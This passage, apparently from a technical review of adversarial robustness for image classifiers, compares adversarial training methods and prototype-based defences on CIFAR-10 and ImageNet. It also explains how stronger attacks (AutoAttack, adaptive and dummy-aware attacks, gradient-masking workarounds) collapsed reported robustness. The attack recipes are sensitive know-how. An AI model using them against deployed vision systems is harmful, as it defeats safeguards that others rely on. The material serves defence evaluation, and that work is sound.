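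If all possible images of different classes lie at least twice the budget $r$ apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists, as explained earlier. Yang and colleagues construct one. Let $\text{dist}(x, X_i)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest member of class $i$. The classifier computes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}(x, X_i)$$

for every class and picks the class with the smallest value. With the CIFAR-10 figures and a budget of eight levels, a perturbed image is at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the classifier gets it right.

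Each $f_i$ is also locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$, meaning that its output changes by at most $1/r$ times the change in its input. Within the budget, it can therefore rise or fall by at most 1. The result suggests slowly changing outputs as a target for training, and methods such as TRADES already penalise a network whose output changes quickly around an image.

### Why existence does not make the classifier learnable

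Computing $f_i$ requires every image that could belong to class $i$, but a learner has only the training set. A classifier that measures distances to the training images instead is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can easily be wrong. A test photograph of a cat is at least 56 levels from every training image of another class, but the nearest training image of a cat may be even further away. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers agree only with unlimited data or full knowledge of the classes.

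The theorem also concerns all possible images, while the measurement covers only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that images of different classes must rarely lie within the budget of each other, since none in the test sets did. But a finite sample can be well separated even when no accurate and robust classifier exists. In the earlier numerical example based on Tsipras and colleagues, each input has 10,000 weak features with standard deviation 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.06. Among 60,000 such inputs, the closest pair from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature. That sample would pass the separation test, although every accurate classifier in that setting is vulnerable to attack.

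The measurement therefore rules out one possible obstacle on CIFAR-10, that images of different classes nearly coincide, but it doesn't prove that the conflict is avoidable for new photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues still offer the better argument for that, which is that people classify perturbed photographs as well as clean ones. Yang and colleagues also built networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets. This shows that a neural network can represent such a classifier, but they left open how to train one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning: "we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well".

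### Accuracy on training images and on new ones

Yang and colleagues compared how networks trained in different ways perform on CIFAR-10 training images and on held-out images. They used ten-step PGD as the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
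| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 0.16 points on the training images but by about 10 points on the test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images, both clean and perturbed, but failed to generalise to new ones. This is what we would expect if limited data were the cause. It doesn't rule out the alternative, because a large network could also memorise a training set from the setting of Tsipras and colleagues, and there it would still do worse on new data however many examples it had seen.

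Smoothness didn't account for the difference either. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each network's output can change within the budget, relative to the change in the image. The average over the test images was 426 for standard training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES. A network trained with a penalty on large gradients was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, at 29, but had only 80.74% clean and 21.32% robust accuracy.

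They then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that it relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of the most accurate robust network from 92.39% to 95.19%. Standard training reached 95.85% without dropout and 96.66% with it, so the loss of clean accuracy shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate robust network rose only from 85.55% to 86.43%, still more than seven points below standard training. Dropout also raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32%, but slightly lowered that of adversarial training. Better generalisation therefore recovered most of the loss of clean accuracy on SVHN but little of it on CIFAR-10, though dropout is only one way to improve generalisation.

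### Self-training with unlabelled images

A more direct test of the limited-data explanation is to add data. Labelling images is expensive, but a network can learn that an image and its perturbed version belong to the same class without knowing the class, and this is much of what it learns in adversarial training. Robust self-training therefore uses unlabelled images. A network with standard training first labels a large set of them, and a new network then learns from both these and the originally labelled images, clean and perturbed. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed this method on the basis of their regression theorem, and Carmon and colleagues (2019) independently used unlabelled photographs in much the same way.

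Robust self-training changes both the loss and the training data. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the loss alone by running a version that used only the labelled CIFAR-10 images. Without new images, the method raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Across three settings of the weight on robustness, clean accuracy was between 83.87% and 85.11%, compared with 83.51% for adversarial training, and robust accuracy was between 39.58% and 41.75%, compared with 43.51%.

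Training on more images can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, credit extra data and image generators with most of the large recent advances on the trade-off. They cite a 2023 method that combined TRADES with a million generated images and reached 91.12% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own adversarially trained network of the same type, a WideResNet-28-10, reached 87.49% and 50.96% without the generated images. Wide networks with standard training reach about 95% clean accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy was roughly half as large with the generated images as without them.

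This result suggests that the main cause is limited data rather than an unavoidable conflict, because in the setting of Tsipras and colleagues no amount of data would have raised both numbers towards 100%. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the 2023 method also trained for at least 400 passes through the data, used larger batches and averaged the network's weights over training. The generator had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so the synthetic images are more varied examples rather than new photographs. The rise in both numbers also doesn't show that more data would eliminate the remaining four points.

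### Weaker perturbations for images near the boundary

Other experiments keep the dataset the same and vary how strongly training perturbs particular images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues asked whether images near the decision boundary need the full perturbation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, but did not perturb images that the network misclassified.

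To sort the correctly classified images, they ran an additional attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one, and counted an image as a boundary image if the attack changed the network's answer. These images lie almost on the boundary, since a change of 0.8/255 is less than one stored level and therefore too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Wang and colleagues then reduced the perturbations for one group of images at a time, to either 0.8/255 or zero, and left the other group at full strength. Weakening the perturbations of the boundary images barely changed robust accuracy during training, and clean accuracy rose with a suitable small perturbation. Robust accuracy fell sharply when they weakened the perturbations of all the other correctly classified images.

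They conclude that a fully perturbed boundary image contains too little that a network can learn and apply to new images. Fitting it anyway adds small, irregular bends to the decision boundary, and the network misclassifies new images that fall into these bends. They describe this as the latent space no longer lining up with the images, since two images may show the same thing while their feature vectors lie on different sides of the boundary.

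The experiment supports the practical advice better than it supports this account. It shows that fully perturbing these images during training lowers clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness, but it doesn't test whether misaligned features are the reason. The images may instead be ambiguous, or too unlike the other training images for the network to learn them robustly from the data it has.

The two groups probably also differ in size, so some difference in robustness would be likely whatever the cause. For a comparable ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 82.92% clean accuracy and 71.43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. So only about 11.5% of test images were correctly classified but within 2/255 of the boundary, and the share within 0.8/255 must be smaller. If the training images are distributed similarly, changing how so few of them are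 treated would be unlikely to affect robust accuracy much.

Clean accuracy also rose only slightly, from 82.92% to 83.69%, with the complete method in *Robust Alignment*, which adds a second component. If standard training reaches about 94%, the treatment of boundary images explains little of the drop in clean accuracy, at least with this threshold.

### Per-image budgets and helper examples

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, had already given every training image its own budget, and recovered much more clean accuracy. Training starts with about ten passes at a uniform budget. After that, each time an image comes up, the program runs PGD with a budget slightly larger than the image's current one. If the network withstands this attack, the program raises the image's budget. If it doesn't, the program repeats the attack at the current budget,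 and lowers the budget only if the network fails again. The program averages the result with the previous value so that budgets change gradually. Here too, images that the network misclassifies enter training unperturbed.

| Dataset and network | Standard training, clean | Uniform budget, clean / robust | Per-image budgets, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.21% | 83.20% / 42.36% | 87.26% / 41.16% |
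| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.88% | 55.11% / 19.91% | 63.90% / 17.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 50.99% / 35.82% | 62.71% / 22.72% |

Training with per-image perturbation budgets recovered between a third and a half of the lost clean accuracy. It lowered robust accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 but by 13 points on ImageNet. Robust accuracy here means accuracy against a 1,000-step PGD attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 16/255 on ImageNet, where the attack targeted a random wrong class.

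The ImageNet results seem to come partly from a smaller average budget. The network with per-image budgets had the higher robust accuracy at 4/255, 61.52% against 50.89%, but the lower at 12/255. Balaji and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR by training networks with uniform budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. For the same robust accuracy, per-image budgets gave higher clean accuracy than any of these, so a smaller average budget can't be the whole explanation.

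Their own explanation is that a uniform budget sets an impossible requirement. They show a training image of a bird that a perturbation can make resemble a deer, and argue that a network forced to classify everything near this image as a bird must misclassify real deer. Distances that Yang and colleagues measured a year later count against this, since no CIFAR-10 test image lies within 56 levels of a training image from another class. A perturbed bird may look like a deer to a person, but no deer in the test set is close enough for the network to misclassify it for that reason alone. Per-image budgets could still help if they spare the network from fitting hard images from which it learns little about others.

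The attacks in that study were all based on PGD, which can overestimate robustness. MMA, a related method by Ding and colleagues, also adapts the budget to each image. In the published CIFAR-10 results that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected, MMA has 85.50% clean accuracy but only 37.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, almost ten points less than their own network with a uniform budget. The two networks come from different papers with different training settings, but the gap is large enough to make it uncertain whether adapting the budget reduces robustness on CIFAR-10 only slightly.

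Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) traced the loss of clean accuracy to excess margin, meaning that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than the budget requires along some directions. Their method adds a helper example for each of the usual perturbed images. The helper example is the original image with twice the perturbation, which puts it outside the budget. Its label is the class that a network with standard training predicts for the ordinary perturbed image. This label is often wrong for the original image, so training on the helper example pulls the boundary back towards that image.

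| Method, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
| Helper examples | 84.90% / 49.08% | 59.19% / 23.75% |

Clean accuracy was two to three points higher on both datasets, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack was higher on one and lower on the other. Part of the difference may come from the training settings, because the papers by Wang, Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both copied the figures for helper examples from earlier papers but reported their own adversarial training runs.

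Some researchers have argued for the opposite, giving images near the boundary more weight. One such method, GAIRAT (2021), has 83.22% clean and 33.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same collection, which makes it far less robust than ordinary adversarial training and hardly more accurate. This agrees with the boundary-image experiment, where emphasizing these images brought no robustness. But MMA, which reduces their perturbations, also did poorly under AutoAttack, so the result doesn't depend only on whether a method puts more or less emphasis on these images.

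### Separate labels for clean and perturbed images

All of these methods train the network to give a clean image and its perturbed version the same class. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspected that this requirement causes the trade-off. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of four adversarial training methods and attacked the four networks separately. For more than 80% of test images, the attack either failed on all four networks or succeeded on all four, and up to 40% of the attacked images fooled all four. Images that fooled one network were also much more likely to fool the other three without any change.

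The pattern shows the same images are hard for different training methods. It doesn't show that the shared label makes them hard, because the four networks also had the same design and the same 50,000 training images. Some of the 40% are probably images that the networks get wrong even without an attack. With ordinary adversarial training, the network gets 17% of the test set wrong without an attack.

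They propose giving every class a partner, called a dummy class, to which the network can assign perturbed images. A network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 then has 20 output scores, including one for "cat" and one for "dummy cat". During training, the label for a clean image of a cat puts 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "dummy cat", and the label for its perturbed version puts the full weight of 1 on "dummy cat". When the network is in use, a final step replaces any predicted dummy class with its partner, so an image classified as "dummy cat" is still labeled a cat.

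The method, DUCAT, minimises an equal mix of the losses on clean and perturbed images. In general form the loss for one image is

$$\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(x;\ \beta_1 \text{ on } y,\ 1-\beta_1 \text{ on } y'\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(x_{\text{adv}};\ 1-\beta_2 \text{ on } y,\ \beta_2 \text{ on } y'\big),$$

where $y'$ is the dummy partner of the correct class $y$, and the main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. The split label for clean images turned out to be important. When Wang, Liu and colleagues put clean images entirely in the real classes and perturbed ones entirely in the dummy classes, accuracy was very high under the PGD attack used in training and collapsed under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 they also start DUCAT only at pass 105 of 130, after a long period of ordinary adversarial training, because an earlier start produced similar overfitting.

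DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61% when added to ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised robust accuracy by half a point when added to TRADES. Simultaneous gains of six and twelve points with ordinary adversarial training would be strong evidence that the shared label causes much of the trade-off, but the measured robust accuracy depends on whether the attack aims at the right target.

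Suppose an attack on an image of a cat has produced the following scores.

| Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Dummy dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A standard attack tries to make some other score exceed the score for "cat". By that criterion it has succeeded, since 5 is larger than 2, and it has no reason to go on. But the classifier's final answer is still "cat", because "dummy cat" maps back to it. To cause a real mistake, the attacker must also bring "dummy cat" below "dog". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, state the correct criterion for a network with $K$ real classes, in which class $y$ has its dummy partner at position $y+K$ and $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. An attack succeeds only if

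$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0.$$

For the scores above, the left side is $5 - 4 = 1$, so the attack has failed, although a further small change might make it succeed.

Applying the final step to the results of a standard attack is therefore not enough. The attack itself has to be optimized for this criterion, since otherwise it pushes images into the dummy class, which DUCAT is trained to treat as a correct answer. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers the scores of the real class and its dummy class together, adjusting the weight on each as it runs. At the same budget of 8/255, it reduced the robust accuracy of DUCAT on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longest version of the new attack, but on either set of figures DUCAT is much less robust than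 the ordinary adversarial training it was meant to improve.

Wang, Liu and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They assumed that an attacker can see the network's weights and all 20 scores but doesn't know which dummy class belongs to which real class. This protection is weak because, as they acknowledge, an attacker who can query the classifier could work out the pairs from a few images. They also tried a PGD attack aimed at randomly chosen classes and found it less effective than the standard one. But a random class is usually a harder target than the most similar one, so a ten-step attack towards it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

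DUCAT does improve clean accuracy, but the improvement no longer stands out once its robust accuracy is put at about 30%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reached 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% robust accuracy under PGD by giving robustness a low weight in TRADES. PGD is a weaker test than an attack designed against DUCAT, so the two robust accuracies aren't strictly comparable. Still, the simplest explanation is that dropping the shared label raised clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

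## Independent attacks on prototype defences trained without adversarial examples

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and takes about ten times the computation of standard training. Around 2019, several groups tried to avoid both problems by reshaping the latent space alone. They hoped that compact, well-separated classes would be enough to keep small perturbations from changing the predicted class, without training on perturbed images. Networks trained this way kept nearly all their clean accuracy and seemed to classify between a quarter and a half of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. When outside researchers attacked two of these defences with better methods, robust accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero.

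### The centre loss

Most of these defences descend from the centre loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2016 for face recognition. For an image of class $y$ with feature vector $f$ and class centre $c_y$, it is

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - c_y\|^2.$$

Training repeatedly updates each centre from the features of its class. The centre loss alone has a useless solution in which the network maps every image to the zero vector and all the centres end up there too. Wen and colleagues therefore added it to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps the classes apart.

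A small centre loss means that unmodified training images land near their centres, but the network may still map a slightly altered image far from its centre. Khan and colleagues prove how much protection a margin in the latent space gives. Suppose that, near an image, the network multiplies the size of changes by at most $L$, and that the predicted class stays the same within a distance $m$ of the image's feature vector. Then no change to the image smaller than $m/L$ can alter the prediction. Increasing $m$ therefore makes the classifier more robust only if $L$ grows by a smaller factor.

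For example, suppose the centres for "cat" and "dog" are 10 apart and a cat image's features are exactly at the cat centre. If the worst permitted perturbation moves the features by 6 towards the dog centre, they pass the halfway point at 5 and the attack succeeds. If every vector in the latent space is doubled, the centres are 20 apart and the halfway point is at 10. The same perturbation now moves the features by 12, so the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

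### Three defences and their claimed results

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, added separation to the centre loss. Their prototype conformity loss for one image, with $K$ classes, is

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \|f - c_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\|\Big).$$

The first term pulls the features towards their own prototype. The sum pushes them away from the other prototypes and pushes the prototypes away from each other. The network learns the prototypes along with its weights, and the training loss also includes cross-entropy. Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet. Accuracy under PGD was 13.56% with the loss at the deepest point alone and 27.23% with the loss at all three.

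They also state that robustness is guaranteed if the closest samples of different classes are separated by a margin of more than $2\lambda$, where perturbations within the budget move features by at most $\lambda$. But nothing in the loss keeps $\lambda$ small. Once the loss is negative, doubling every latent vector lowers it further, even though this doubles both $\lambda$ and the margin.

A second version adds adversarial training on a mix of clean and perturbed images. Mustafa and colleagues reported 91.89% clean accuracy for it, about a point more than their network with standard training, so on those figures adversarial training no longer reduced clean accuracy.

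Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. (Pang later led the work on SCORE.) They argued that packing the features of a class densely together would give the network enough examples in each part of the latent space. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss has the same form as the centre loss,

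$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - c_y^*\|^2,$$

but the centres $c^*$ stay fixed throughout training. This prevents the collapse to zero, so the loss needs no cross-entropy term. All the centres have length 10 and point as far away from each other as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron.

A 32-layer ResNet trained with this loss had 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy and 4.3% for cross-entropy plus the ordinary centre loss. With randomly placed fixed centres it still had 18.4%, so compactness seemed to matter more than the exact arrangement. The argument about data is weaker than these results make it seem, because the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is about the number of independent examples, and moving the features of 50,000 images closer together doesn't add any.

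Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, also fixed the prototypes $p_j$ in advance. They spread them out with 100 steps of gradient descent on an objective that rewards distance between prototypes, then trained a ResNet-18 with the loss

$$L = \big(1 - d(f, p_y)\big)^2.$$

They call $d$ a distance, but the loss pulls features onto the prototype only if $d$ is a similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match. Output size and training length affected robustness far more than clean accuracy. Across five combinations of the two, clean accuracy ranged from 89.5% to 91.1%, and accuracy under PGD ranged from 37.2% to 48.7%.

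The table gives the claimed results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean, standard training | Clean, with defence | Claimed robust accuracy (PGD steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 90.80% | 90.45% | 27.2% (10) |
| Same, with adversarial training | 90.80% | 91.89% | 46.7% (10) |
| MMC loss, 32 layers | 92.9% | 92.7% | 24.8% (50) |
| MMC loss, 110 layers | 94.7% | 93.6% | 31.4% (50) |
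| Deep Repulsive Prototypes | 93.7% | 92.0% | 48.4% (100) |

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 described at the start had 83.78% clean accuracy and 48.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the last row is right, Deep Repulsive Prototypes match that robustness with eight points more clean accuracy and no adversarial training.

### AutoAttack on the same defences

Croce and Hein's tests included the defences of Mustafa and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues. The next table shows accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks and under all four combined, with an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

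| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean | Reported robust | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| MMC loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MMC loss with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
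| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Of the 10,000 test images, the network trained with the prototype conformity loss classified 28 correctly under attack, and the network trained with the MMC loss classified none correctly. Pang and colleagues had reported the 31.4% figure for their 110-layer network. Neither 89.16% nor 32.32% appears in the tables of Mustafa and colleagues, so it is uncertain which version of the prototype conformity network Croce and Hein attacked. Their result neither confirms nor refutes the 46.7% claimed with adversarial training.

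With adversarial training, the MMC network did keep substantial robustness, but it is hard to credit the centres for this. Pang and colleagues had reported 55.0% for it under PGD, about one point more than the 53.9% for the same kind of network trained adversarially with cross-entropy. AutoAttack then lowered the MMC figure by 11.5 points, so that small advantage is no longer evidence that the loss helps. The network from Mądry and colleagues lost 3 points and ended up ahead in both clean and robust accuracy. However, it has a different, wider design, and Croce and Hein didn't attack the cross-entropy network that Pang and colleagues had trained for comparison, so they didn't settle whether the MMC loss helps or hurts.

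These two defences weren't unusual. Among 49 published models without a random component, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of eight by more than 30 percentage points. It also lowered the figure in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than ten points in seven of them. The most robust networks tested used variants of adversarial training. The models aren't a random sample, since some authors never replied to requests for theirs, but it is hard to see how this would make published defences look worse than they are.

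### How losses based on distance can mask gradients

The MMC network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD on the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under targeted APGD. Both attacks use gradients and nearly the same search, so most of the apparent robustness came from the loss that the first attack maximised. This is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't lead the attack to them.

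If the network gives class $i$ the score $z_i$ and the probability $p_i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this would do no harm in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds very small numbers to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD then leaves the input unchanged.

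The MMC loss leads to this situation. With ten classes, each centre of length 10 has an inner product of 100 with itself and about −11 with every other centre. If an image's features sit on the correct centre and the head uses these inner products as scores, each wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-111}$, or roughly $10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. If all centres and features were ten times shorter, the classifier would make the same decisions, but the correct class would get a probability of only about 25% and the gradient would be usable. Compactness adds to the problem by drawing as many images as possible into the region where the gradient disappears. The prototype conformity loss carries a similar risk because it keeps falling as the latent space expands.

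This is why Croce and Hein gave targeted APGD a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. For a target class $t$ it is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the target, and any common factor in the scores cancels out. Croce and Hein confirmed the role of scale on a different published defence, whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

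Gradient-based attacks can also fail because the network's output changes abruptly. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output nearby. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images this network classified correctly, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

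### Attacks written for a particular defence

Pang and colleagues knew about gradient masking and didn't rely on cross-entropy attacks. They wrote adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Their untargeted version of PGD raised the MMC loss itself, moving the features as far as possible from the correct centre. But features can move away from the correct centre without getting closer to a wrong one.

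With three classes, the centres lie at (10, 0), (−5, 8.7) and (−5, −8.7). Suppose an image of the first class has features at (11, 0). The quickest way to raise the loss is to push the features further out. At (15, 0) the loss has risen from 0.5 to 12.5, but the prediction is the same, because the features are 5 from the correct centre and almost 22 from either of the others. A better objective compares the distance to the nearest wrong centre with the distance to the correct one, which directs the attack towards the boundary between them. Pang and colleagues recommended this objective in their appendix for causing a wrong answer, but used it only in an attack that measures perturbations by their overall length. Their PGD and gradient-free attacks, which produced the main results, used the plain distance.

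In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, including the MMC loss. Almost all had already faced adaptive attacks by their own authors. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of an undefended network. They classify the MMC case under two of their recurring themes, changing the attack's objective and trying other ways of optimising it, which is consistent with the original objective being weak.

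They found no universal recipe. For each defence they read the paper and the code, guessed where the original evaluation might have gone wrong, wrote a simpler loss aimed at that point, and revised it when the attack fell short. Several techniques recur:

- If one step of the defence has no useful gradient, the attack runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.
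- If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many runs.
- Instead of pushing an image away from its class, the attack can pick an image of another class and make the network's internal features match those of that image.

Tramèr and colleagues used feature matching mainly against defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The technique also seems well suited to attacking prototype defences, because every wrong class has a compact cluster to target.

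They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so defeating all thirteen doesn't provide an estimate of how often defences fail. They also stress that some of the underlying techniques may still have merit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts similar, earlier failures. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a single conference depended on misleading gradients, and defeated all seven. The paper nonetheless describes adversarial training as robust in practice.

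### The usual checks and what passing them shows

Researchers who propose a defence now usually test it for gradient masking. They run more attack steps, restart the attack from several random points, enlarge the perturbation budget, try attacks that don't use gradients, and attack the defence's own loss. For all three defences, the researchers ran some of these checks and took the results as evidence against masking.

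Once an attack has converged, more steps should make little difference. For the MMC network, accuracy under targeted PGD fell from 48.7% with 10 steps to 26.6% with 50, then stayed about the same up to 200, although the true accuracy under attack was zero. When accuracy levels off, the attack has stopped improving on its objective, but that objective may be the wrong one. Restarts have the same limitation because they all use the same objective.

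Step size also matters. Mustafa and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel value that starts at one edge of the permitted range can't reach the other, because that would take twenty steps in the same direction. The typical run described earlier, whose steps are a quarter of the budget, can cross the whole range.

Raising the budget should eventually bring accuracy down to zero, since an attacker with no limit can replace the entire image. The network of Mustafa and colleagues also passed this check. Serban and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255 and found that their CIFAR-10 network kept more than 60% of its original robust accuracy. They present this as an advantage over adversarial training, and it may be one, but accuracy would also fall slowly if the attack used the larger budget poorly. By comparison, the adversarially trained cross-entropy network of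 Pang and colleagues kept about 40% of its robust accuracy when the budget doubled, falling from 53.9% to 21.5%.

An attack that doesn't use gradients has less information than one that does, so it should do worse. If it does better, the gradients are misleading. This test reveals misleading gradients in the MMC network, which had 35.82% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack and 89.48% under APGD on cross-entropy. It doesn't reveal a problem with the prototype conformity loss, where accuracy was 33.91% under Square Attack and 8.16% under APGD on cross-entropy, even though true robustness was almost nil.

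Pang and colleagues had also tested their defence with SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. As they increased the number of random changes per step from 128 to 8,192, accuracy dropped from 57.0% to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% they had measured with ten steps of PGD. They concluded that the robustness was real. But both attacks used the plain distance to the correct centre, so their agreement showed that the gradients of that objective were accurate, but was no evidence that the objective was a good one.

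Images perturbed to fool a different network are an even easier test. Mustafa and colleagues reported 88.8% accuracy on such images for their adversarially trained version, and Serban and colleagues reported 72.5%. Both figures are higher than under direct attack, as expected, but most defences would pass this test because the attacker has no access to the defended network. Attacking the full training loss, including the prototypes, barely changed the accuracy of Mustafa and colleagues' version without adversarial training, which went from 27.2% to 27.09%.

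Every attack, including AutoAttack, gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. AutoAttack measured 18.50% for the k-winners-take-all defence, but Croce and Hein reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images just by giving Square Attack more attempts. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack for DUCAT, the method with dummy classes, that cut its robust accuracy to about half of what AutoAttack had measured.

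Neither large re-evaluation covers Deep Repulsive Prototypes, because both date from 2020, before Serban and colleagues published the method. They tested it using PGD with up to 100 steps, larger budgets and images transferred from another network, but did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. The MMC loss had passed more demanding tests than these before its robust accuracy dropped to zero. The claimed 48.4% is best treated as unconfirmed and probably much too high, since the training does nothing to limit how far a small change in the image can move the features.

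## Class prototypes combined with adversarial training

The prototype defences of 2019 to 2021 arranged the latent space but did not limit how far a perturbation could move an image's features within it. Adversarial training does limit this movement, because it penalises the network whenever a perturbed image's features land in the wrong place. Networks that combine the two keep substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. In the most detailed recent test, their clean accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 and two points higher on CIFAR-100, while their robust accuracy was higher by a point or less. It is uncertain how much of these gains the prototypes caused.

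### Features and class vectors on a sphere

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) changes the head of the network. A linear head scores each class by multiplying the length of the feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A network can therefore lower its loss just by lengthening the feature vectors of images it already classifies correctly. An attack can also change the loss by changing the length of the feature vector, without bringing the image any closer to a wrong class.

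Hypersphere embedding rescales every feature vector and every weight vector to length 1. They then all lie on a sphere, and only the angle $\theta_j$ between the features and the vector of class $j$ matters. The loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L_{\text{HE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

The scale $s$ sets how quickly the probabilities change with the angle, and the margin $m$ makes the task harder during training. Typical values are $s = 15$ and $m = 0.2$.

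Suppose an image of a cat has a cosine of 0.5 with the cat vector and 0.4 with the dog vector, and ignore the other classes. The classifier picks "cat" and, without the margin, gives it a probability of 82%. With the margin, training treats the cosine for "cat" as 0.3, so the probability falls to 18% and the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.7. Training keeps increasing the correct class's lead until it is clearly more than 0.2.

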